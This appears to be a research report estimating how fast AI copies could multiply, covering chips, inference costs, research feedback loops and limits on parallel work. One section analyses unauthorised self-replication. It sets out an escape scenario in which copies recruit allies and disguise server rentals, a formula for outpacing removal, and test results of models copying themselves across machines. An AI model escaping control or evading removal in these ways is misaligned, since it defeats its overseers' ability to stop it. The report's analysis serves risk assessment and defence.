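Silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were not a constraint when Dean wrote. AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. But he expects their share to rise to as much as 40 percent by 2027, after which AI companies can no longer expand by taking over capacity from makers of phones and laptops. He thinks production will then grow only 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the stock would grow about 1.7-fold a year and take nearly nine years to grow a hundredfold.

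Money may run short even sooner. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 percent a year. Five more years of growth at that rate would multiply AI spending by 14, to more than a tenth of current world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, five of these companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Epoch AI concludes that growth on the recent scale can continue only if AI transforms the economy.

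The stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If companies spent the same amount each year and a dollar bought 30 percent more computing power each year, the stock would grow by about three quarters in the first year, starting from the present growth rate. Growth would then gradually slow.

Electricity is another limit. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Newer chips do more with each watt, so demand for power grows more slowly than computing capacity. Dean still expects power demand to double every year and to reach about 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Three more doublings would take it to about 500 gigawatts, more than a third of the combined capacity of all power stations in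 the United States. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so demand seems unlikely to keep doubling every year into the 2030s.

### Cheaper inference and the 25-fold estimate

Better software can raise the ceiling without any new chips. Most of the evidence for this comes from prices. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. At those rates, the same budget would run a hundred times as many systems after about eight months to two years.

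In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) combine software and hardware into one estimate of how fast the "AI population" can grow. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold fall, or about 10-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives an AI population that can grow about 25-fold a year.

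In a note, they say the estimate holds only if all of the growth goes into running more systems and the ability of those systems stays the same. If today's best model could do a particular job, in a year the world could run 25 times as many systems that do it equally well. They regard this as a conservative way to measure progress, since fewer but cleverer systems might achieve more.

Even if this condition holds, 25 may be too high. Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which the growth in computing power already includes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount a dollar of hardware can compute grows 1.35-fold a year. Dividing the 10 by 1.35 lowers the total from 25 to about 18. Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. In addition, a small model that does well on a test may do badly at a long and messy job.

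Another problem is their theoretical argument. They say that when the effective computing power used in training doubles, the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability very roughly halves, and that effective training compute is growing about 10-fold a year. ("Effective" means that better training methods count as if they were extra chips.) But in a note to the same passage, they work through the case of language models and get a different ratio. To halve a model's size without losing ability, a developer needs four times the effective training compute. A 10-fold increase then cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2, and the population would grow 8-fold a year, which is still much faster than the chip stock is growing.

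These rates apply to a fixed level of ability rather than to a particular model. The cheap model that outscored GPT-3.5 was Llama 3.1 8B, which another company, Meta, had trained from scratch. The number of systems at GPT-3.5's level could therefore rise enormously while the number of copies of GPT-3.5 itself fell to zero. An operator can make a particular set of weights somewhat cheaper to run, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, but most of the fall in cost comes from replacing one model with another. A population that grows 25-fold a year at a fixed level of ability will probably consist of many different models, which is a problem for anyone who expects the copies to act together because they are identical.

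### Why copies of the best model increase more slowly

Companies rarely use all their gains in efficiency to run more copies of the same model. They also train larger models and let them compute for longer on each task, because customers will pay for better work. In the formula, both *e* and *d* rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people tend to use models close to the best available. If the increases in *e* and *d* cancelled exactly, the number of copies of the best model would grow only as fast as the hardware did.

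In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company increases the hardware on which it runs AI researchers from 4,000 to 10,000 of its own specialised chips between the first and last quarters of the year. Its best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion. The number of copies only doubles, from 300,000 to 600,000, though 2.5 times the hardware and a model one fifth the size might suggest a rise of about 12-fold. The company uses some of its gains to make each copy nearly twice as fast, but total token output still rises only 3.7-fold. In this scenario, AI goes from excellent programmer to superintelligence within the year, so even very rapid progress in ability need not mean a rapid increase in numbers.

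The share of a company's machines used to run AI researchers also stays small in this forecast, at 6 percent. Most of the rest are used for training, experiments and producing training data. Dean argues that a larger share would give the company plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments.

Newer models limit how far the number of copies of any one model can grow. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company finishes new models in March, August and December 2027. If its hardware grows 3.4-fold a year, a model that is the best for five months can benefit from only about two thirds more hardware before its successor begins to take over the machines. An old model can keep its customers for a while, but each month it competes with something better or cheaper.

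### How long a hundredfold rise takes

A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year takes ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years to grow a hundredfold, where ln is the natural logarithm. This time varies greatly depending on the quantity.

| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Years to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | The world's AI chips, in Dean's forecast | 5.7 |
| 3.4-fold | The leading company's chips, in the same forecast | 3.8 |
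| 4.6-fold | The world's hardware capacity for agents, in Epoch AI's latest figure | 3.0 |
| 8-fold | Systems at a fixed level of ability, with the slower gain in efficiency | 2.2 |
| 25-fold | Systems at a fixed level of ability, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1.4 |

If OpenAI's 7 million worker-equivalents grew a hundredfold, they would become 700 million, about 14 percent of the world's working-age population. New laws and new power stations can easily take more than 1.4 years, whereas 5.7 years leaves time for several rounds of both. The second premise of the argument from numbers requires the copies to multiply faster than their opponents can respond. Whether they can therefore depends on whether they must match the best systems available at the time or only today's systems. If they must match the best available, their number grows roughly with the hardware, and governments and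 companies can see new factories and data centres coming well in advance.

### When the copies do the research

The rates above all assume that research continues at roughly its present pace. Karnofsky expected copies to speed up research by finding ways to run more copies. Chan and colleagues study this loop in detail, assuming that AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI and that the stock of chips stays the same.

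Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Their model, which economists use for innovation in general, is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

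While people do the research, *E* grows slowly. Once AI systems do all of it, *E* is proportional to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation makes the yearly growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before.

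Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles in the long run when research labour doubles once. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling the workforce more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce, and so on.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90 percent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who drew on related estimates, put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

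To see how quickly the loop could run, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39. Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is about how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. For the growth rate to reach ten times its starting value, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

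4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At the end of this period, AI would make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues were studying the speed of progress, but their calculation also applies to the number of copies. Nine doublings multiply *A* by 512. If all of the improvement went into inference efficiency, chips that could run 20 million AI researchers at the start could run about 10 billion 17 months later. A hundredfold rise would take around 16 months, nearly the same as at MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold rate, but with no additional chips.

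The result is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* is 0.73, the bottom of the first interval, and β stays at 1.01, each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the last. The first seven doublings, which multiply *A* by 128, then take about five years. With the central estimates, they take 16 months. Both results are consistent with the evidence from that area of research.

The historical estimates of *r* also may not apply here. They measure the efficiency of training, whereas the size of the workforce depends on the efficiency of inference, and nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. They also come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Some methods work well only on a large scale, so extra chips may have produced some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers. If so, the true *r* is lower when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates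 leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools, and including these would raise *r*.

A shortage of chips for experiments could stop the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and those tests compete for chips with the running copies. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and better methods might let them predict more. But small tests may miss effects that matter only in large models.

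Training data could run short too. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it can't check a new drug that way, so the method may do much less for skills that people can test only in the physical world. AI research is closer to programming, so the loop might start there.

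Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, no matter how many researchers there are. By the end of the 17-month calculation, doublings take less than three weeks, so progress at that speed would have to come from changes to existing models or from much shorter training runs.

This loop cannot begin until AI systems do the research almost entirely by themselves. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The loop is a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but forecasts should not yet assume that the 17 months have begun.

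### Forecasts to 2050

Forecasts for later decades usually start from how people will want to use AI systems. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates the number of AI systems that behave enough like individuals to raise the question of whether they deserve moral consideration. Such a system should have several of five traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. For each possible use, from virtual friends to military drones, Shiller estimates how many people or organisations would adopt it.

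The median forecast is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The number would grow about 2.2-fold a year in the early 2030s, close to Dean's rate for chips, but only about 12 percent a year from 2035 to 2050. Growth slows because people need only a limited number of virtual friends and assistants. Shiller thinks demand rather than computing power will limit the number for most uses.

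The estimates are very uncertain. The upper estimate for 2030 is 2.3 billion, almost 500 times the median, though it assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at once. The averages are far above the medians, at 265 million in 2030 and 12 billion in 2050, because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers. Simulated people and replacements for office workers make up much of the total in those scenarios. This matters for the argument from numbers because a company's demand for research or office work isn't limited in the way that a person's need for companionship is.

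Shiller's second method starts from the supply of chips. If 0.01 percent of the world's AI computing power went to digital minds, it could support 44 million of them in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. At the same rate, all of the computing power in 2030 could support 440 billion. But the calculation uses Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as its benchmark, and systems that can do a skilled worker's job may need far more computation.

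Shiller counts digital minds from the user's point of view, so the number of running copies can be much smaller. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so one copy running continuously could serve as 28 virtual friends. If all 253 million digital minds in the median forecast for 2035 were virtual friends, about 9 million copies would be running at a time.

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (2025) predicts a much larger number, 2 to 5 trillion AI agents by 2036. It counts chatbots and digital assistants, but also "distributed microservices", small programs that each do one job within a larger piece of software. A single website can use hundreds of them. The forecast may be useful for planning networks, but it is almost no help in estimating how many AI systems could do a person's work.

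### One, three and five years ahead

A forecast has to specify whether it is about the best systems of the future or systems as good as today's. The table below covers both, starting from the end of 2026. The first two rows assume that the world's stock of chips grows 2.25-fold in 2027, as Dean forecast, and 1.7-fold a year after that, when wafers become scarce. They also assume that the share of chips used to run models stays the same.

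| What it counts | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best systems of the day, which use up all gains in efficiency | 2 times | 6 times | 18 times |
| Systems at today's level, 3.2 times cheaper to run each year | 7 times | 200 times | 6,000 times |
| Systems at today's level, if 25-fold growth continues | 25 times | 16,000 times | 10 million times |

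The first two rows give a reasonable range: 2 to 7 times as many copies after one year, 6 to 200 times after three, and 18 to 6,000 times after five. The 25-fold rate could hold for a year, but five years of it would turn OpenAI's 7 million worker-equivalents into 70 trillion, and it's hard to imagine who would pay for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect growth to average just over 10-fold a year over a decade, unless a feedback loop takes hold.

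The numbers could fall outside this range. A research loop with *r* well above 1 could multiply them by a further 100 or more within a year and a half of full automation. Hardware capacity for agents may also continue to grow faster than the number of H100-equivalents. But the best systems may compute for longer and longer on each task, which would make even the first row too high. A collapse in investment, a war over Taiwan or a law that limits data centres would also slow the growth.

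All the chips in Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 could support 580 million worker-equivalents. If that number grew at the rate in the first row, it would reach 1.3 billion after one year, 3.7 billion after three and more than 10 billion after five. It would pass the world's working-age population of 5 billion during the fourth year, provided that the systems could do those people's jobs and nobody needed the chips for anything else.

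## Copies that spread without an operator's permission

The growth rates so far assume that people supply the machines, and people can stop supplying them. Copies that found their own machines could multiply whether or not anyone approved. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, call this autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model installs and spreads itself without human control. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, have done something similar for decades. The fastest crossed the internet in minutes, but a large AI model could not spread nearly that fast.

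### Why a large model cannot spread like a worm

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 computers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at that rate. Slammer needed about ten minutes to reach 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, because its own traffic clogged the networks and more and more of its attempts reached machines that were immune or already infected. Anything that spreads through a fixed stock of machines slows down as fewer vulnerable ones remain.

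Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was only 376 bytes long and fit into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was about ten times larger and had to wait for each target to answer, so the number of machines it infected took 37 minutes to double. Slammer needed no special hardware, because it ran on ordinary servers that had a flawed piece of Microsoft software.

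Some of the largest AI models probably have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At four bits per weight, 5 trillion weights take up 2.5 terabytes, about six billion times as much as Slammer's packet. At 100 megabits a second, a typical speed for a good server in Slammer's day, transferring the file would take more than two days. Inside a data centre it would take only minutes, but links that fast mostly connect machines with the same owner.

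A transfer of that size is also hard to hide. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared sending even 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain.

Once the weights have been copied, they need hardware to run on. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2.5 terabytes of weights take up 32 of them, with almost no room left for the caches that each stream of work needs. A server usually holds eight of these chips, so the model needs four servers with fast links between them. Few people outside large companies and research centres have that much hardware, and those who do tend to notice when it is in use.

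Smaller models need far less hardware, so they could spread most easily, but they are also among the least capable. Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which each had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55. The model ran, but slowly. At the same ratio, a model with 5 trillion weights would need nearly 2,900 boxes, which would have to exchange results for every token.

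### What sustained spread requires

An unauthorised population of copies needs the weights, hardware to run them on, a way to pay for that hardware or avoid paying, and enough time before someone removes it.

Companies that keep their weights private guard the files, and running a model does not give it access to its own weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so access to weights is not an obstacle for those models. Copies also need hardware, which can be rented or seized. Renting leaves payment records, and the owner of a seized machine may notice that it has slowed down.

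Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before Slammer spread, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it. Many network operators began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues point out that a quieter worm could have stopped sending traffic after ten minutes and stayed on those machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified.

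A population that grows more slowly gives defenders more time. If the number of infected machines doubles every three days, it grows by about 1 percent in an hour. A response that would have been far too late for Slammer would be early here, if someone noticed the problem and could reach the machines.

These conditions can be put into one formula. Let *M* be the number of unauthorised instances, each with its own hardware. Each instance earns *v* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Starting another costs *k* dollars. Each instance also seizes enough hardware for *a* new instances a day, and defenders remove a fraction *x* of all instances every day. If the instances spend their whole surplus on expansion, then

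d*M*/d*t* = *M* × [(*v* − *c*) ÷ *k* + *a* − *x*]

The population grows only if the sum in brackets is above zero, which means that an average instance has to pay for or seize hardware for more than one successor before somebody removes it. On seized hardware, *c* is close to zero because the owner pays for the electricity.

Suppose an instance rents 32 H100s at $2 an hour each, or $1,536 a day, and earns $2,000 a day. It has $464 a day left over, so if a successor costs $5,000 to set up, saving for one takes about 11 days. If defenders remove instances after a week on average, the population shrinks. If instances last 22 days on average, each leaves two successors, and the population doubles about every two weeks. The prices are invented, but the example shows how much growth depends on removal. Defenders can shrink the population without finding every instance, as long as they find instances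 faster, on average, than the instances can replace themselves.

Competition makes it hard for an unauthorised copy to earn the surplus honestly. If companies sell the same model's work to anyone, the price of that work falls towards the cost of running the model, much as wages fell for Hanson's copied lawyers. A copy that pays the market rate for chips would then have almost no money left to expand. Fraud or stolen hardware could give it a surplus, but the victims would have a reason to look for the copy.

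### Karnofsky's "dry tinder"

In Karnofsky's second scenario on Cold Takes, cautious people keep the number of AI systems low, so a system that escapes has no competition. Nearly all of the world's computing power is running no human-level AI, which he describes with a phrase from Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Once one system has broken out and copied itself, the copies recruit human allies and earn money, which the allies spend on more servers. To an outsider, this might look like people renting computers to trade on financial markets. The copies might not need allies to rent the servers, since a customer can do that without appearing in person.

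Caution makes *v* − *c* large. With few authorised copies, a copy's work would sell for roughly what a skilled person charges, while the hardware would be cheap because nobody else was allowed to use it for human-level AI. A limit on the number of copies would therefore increase the reward for breaking it, so governments would need to know who was renting large amounts of computing power and for what.

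The situation today is quite different. Companies are running millions of copies, and computing power will probably be scarce soon, so a rogue copy would have to outbid paying customers for chips. The models that could most easily find hardware today are also much weaker than the system Karnofsky imagined.

### Tests of the separate skills

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, covers the skills that self-replication would require: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, getting a model running on it and staying there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

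AISI nevertheless thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a model on new hardware and keep it there. Those later stages matter most for growth, because a copy must stay on a machine long enough to produce another.

A model's average score on separate skills is also a poor guide to whether it can complete the whole sequence. If four stages each succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, all four would succeed in only about 13 percent of attempts. The real figure could be higher, because a model can sometimes try again after a failure. It could also be zero, because a model with a good average may still fail one essential test every time.

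Tests like these are better at ruling out the ability than at proving it. The tasks are simplified, so a model that fails nearly all of them would probably fail in reality too, unless the testers missed a better way of using it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told. AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. The scores also don't measure the surplus a copy could earn or how fast defenders would remove it, both of which are part of the growth condition.

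### Whole sequences in 2026

In 2026, researchers began to report that AI models could complete every step of copying themselves to other computers. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to do this in a controlled network. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts, and a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent, according to Euronews (2026). In one run, the small model spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped the run while the last copy was still working.

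Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 81 percent, up from about 5 percent for an earlier Claude model a year before. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the Claude agents installed Qwen on the target machine instead of copying themselves, because models that people reach through a company's service have no access to their own weights.

This makes the 81 percent a poor guide to how a population would grow. Claude makes the first copy, but that copy is Qwen, so Qwen's 33 percent success rate applies from then on. At that rate, an instance needs three attempts on average to produce one successor. For the population to grow, it would have to make more than three before anyone removed it. The success rate outside the test would also be lower, because Palisade put the security flaws in the test systems on purpose. O'Reilly called such test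 environments "soft jelly" compared with a company network that has even moderate monitoring.

In research published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied cheap household devices instead of servers. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the whole sequence, and it reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four out of five trials. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success rate on one part of the job rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. A population that learns in this way could improve as it spreads, even though the weights stay the same.

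If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, with working replicators possible soon after. They expect the number of infected devices to double within days. At one doubling every three days, 15 TV boxes would become about a million in seven weeks. If each instance needs 15 boxes, a million boxes could run about 67,000 instances of a small, slow model, while OpenAI alone was probably running at least a million copies of far better models in late 2025. A million hijacked devices could seriously damage websites and networks, but they would add little to the skilled work that AI systems can do.

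Several specialists thought Anthropic had overstated the danger. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the software project Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

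Others disagreed mainly about timing and novelty. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, says he would have started worrying in about summer 2027 rather than at the end of 2026. Michael Bailey, who studies networks of hijacked devices at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to arrive but doubts that they will do anything new. Criminals already control such networks, and in 2016 one called Mirai knocked large websites offline. Its makers had to adapt it by hand to each new kind of device, and Bailey expects AI to take over that work. In the growth formula, easier adaptation raises *a*, the rate at which each instance seizes new hardware. Defenders can use AI too, which would raise *x*.

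### Open weights and download counts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, copying them is permitted. A person who runs ten thousand copies on their own machines breaks no rule simply by running them, but running them on someone else's hardware can still be unauthorised.

AISI estimates that open models trail the best private ones by four to eight months, depending on the measure. If a private model gained the ability to replicate itself, a freely available model could therefore have the same ability within a year. People can also remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and the developer cannot recall the files. An unauthorised copy of a popular open model on a rented server would look much like the thousands of legitimate ones.

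Downloads are a poor measure of how far such a model has spread, because a download only puts a file on a disk. Many people try a model once and delete it, and an automated system may download the same file again every time it restarts. Both make the count too high. But a cloud company can download a model once and run it on thousands of chips for its customers, so a model with a million downloads may have fewer running copies than one with a thousand. The people who know how many copies are running are mostly the owners of the hardware.

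## What more copies add to a piece of work

More copies make a side stronger only if they get more done, whether an operator started them or they spread by themselves. The third premise of the argument from numbers is that output grows in proportion to the number of copies, so a million copies do a million times the work of one. This is roughly true when each copy has its own job, such as answering a different customer. It is often false when many copies share one job, because some steps have to wait for others, the copies make the same mistakes, and dividing up the work takes effort.

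### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, sets an upper limit on how much extra workers can speed up a job. Let *s* be the share of the job that consists of sequential steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the rest divides perfectly among *N* copies, they finish the job faster than one copy would by a factor of

1 ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*]

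Suppose one copy needs 100 hours for a job, and 10 of those hours are sequential. Ten copies do the other 90 hours of work in 9 hours, so they finish in 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies finish in 10.9 hours. A million copies finish in 10 hours and a third of a second. No number of copies can finish this job more than ten times as fast. If half of a job is sequential, the limit is a factor of two.

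The law is about one job of fixed size. A company with a million contracts to draft can give one to each of a million copies, and all of them will be ready in the time that one contract takes. So more copies can raise total output even when they can't speed up any single piece of work. The difference matters most when two sides are racing to finish the same thing.

Sequential steps matter more as the workforce grows. In the 100-hour job, going from one copy to two saves 45 hours, while going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 saves less than three minutes. An online comment, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, argues that Amdahl's Law should affect human and AI researchers equally, so it gives no reason to change an estimate of how long research will take. That is reasonable if the AI workforce is about as large as the human one, but the argument from numbers is about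 a much larger AI workforce.

Faster copies shorten the sequential steps as well. In Dean's forecast, 1,000 specialised chips could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies at 30 times the speed. If the job takes one slow copy 100 hours, the slow copies together would finish it in about 10 hours and the fast ones in about 20 minutes, even though the fast copies produce only a fifteenth as much text in total. This works only if the sequential steps are the model's own thinking, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a step like an eight-hour battery test.

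Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that several advances in AI came from more sequential computation. For example, language models stalled on hard mathematics until they began writing out intermediate steps. If this is right, one copy that thinks for a long time can sometimes solve a problem that many copies thinking briefly cannot.

### Repeated attempts and their ceiling

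Copies can also help without dividing a job at all, by each attempting the whole of it. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 copies will succeed 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 copies will succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time. Enough copies of a model that almost always fails can therefore produce a success very reliably.

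The operator also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy if the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, because a computer can run the tests on every attempt. It is much harder if the task is to choose a business strategy. A thousand copies may produce one excellent strategy and 999 poor ones, and the operator may not be able to tell which one is excellent.

Even with a perfect check, more attempts help only on problems that the model has some chance of solving. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems. On each attempt, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving any one of 200 problems, a 1 percent chance on another 400, and no chance on the remaining 400. One attempt at each problem solves 104 on average. A hundred attempts at each solve about 454, and a thousand solve nearly 600, which is the most that any number of attempts can solve.

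The copies' errors are correlated, so if one copy fails on a problem, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Every copy fails on the 400 impossible problems. A forecaster who knew only the average success rate, 10.4 percent, and treated the attempts as independent would therefore overestimate the benefit of more copies. The formula would give a near-certain chance of solving any problem within 100 attempts.

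When nobody can check the answers, the copies can vote on them, but correlated errors limit this method too. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them each copy is right 80 percent of the time, and on the other 30 only 30 percent of the time. One copy gets 65 right on average. A majority vote of 1,001 copies gets 70 right, because the majority is almost certain to be right on each question in the first group and wrong on each question in the second.

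Something similar happens when copies average their estimates of a quantity, such as the cost of a bridge. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then *N* copies are worth as much as

*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two, and so are a million copies.

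### Why copies make the same mistakes

All copies of a model have the same weights, so if one lacks a fact or a method, they all do. Models usually choose each token partly at random, which makes their answers differ, but this randomness can't add knowledge that the weights lack. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) calls the current lack of variety among copies "a severe limitation". He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

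*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) measures how the diversity of agents in simulations changes as their number grows, when all of them use the same model, Qwen3-32B. With an existing method, going from 100 agents to 500 raised the simulation's realism score only from 81.8 to 82.0 percent, while the agents' diversity score fell from 43.2 to 33.3 percent. According to the paper, diversity fell because repeated summarising made the agents behave more and more alike. A method that preserved more of the differences between agents did better with 500 of them, scoring 85.3 percent for realism and 56.9 percent for diversity. Agents that behave alike will tend to make the same errors, but diversity of this kind does not guarantee independent errors, because agents can behave differently and still share a false belief.

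An operator can make copies more varied by giving them different information or instructions, or by training some of them further. Trammell expects AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain. Mixing models from several companies may also add variety, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

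### Google's comparison of teams and single agents

Agents that work together can share what they find and correct each other, unlike agents making separate attempts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study mainly by researchers at Google, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by comparing single agents with teams of up to four. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

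They organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers together. Centralised teams had a lead agent that handed out tasks and checked the results. In decentralised teams the agents debated as equals, and hybrid teams had a leader but also let members talk directly to each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using six sets of tasks. The table shows average success rates, rounded to the nearest percent.

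| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis improved most, by 81 percent with a centralised team. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of room to do them in depth.

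In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, managing the inventory to a second and crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up much of the team's budget.

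Averaged over all the tasks, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents. Teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, although decentralised teams were an exception on the office tasks. The small differences on software repair and command-line tasks may mean very little, since each of those sets had only 20 tasks.

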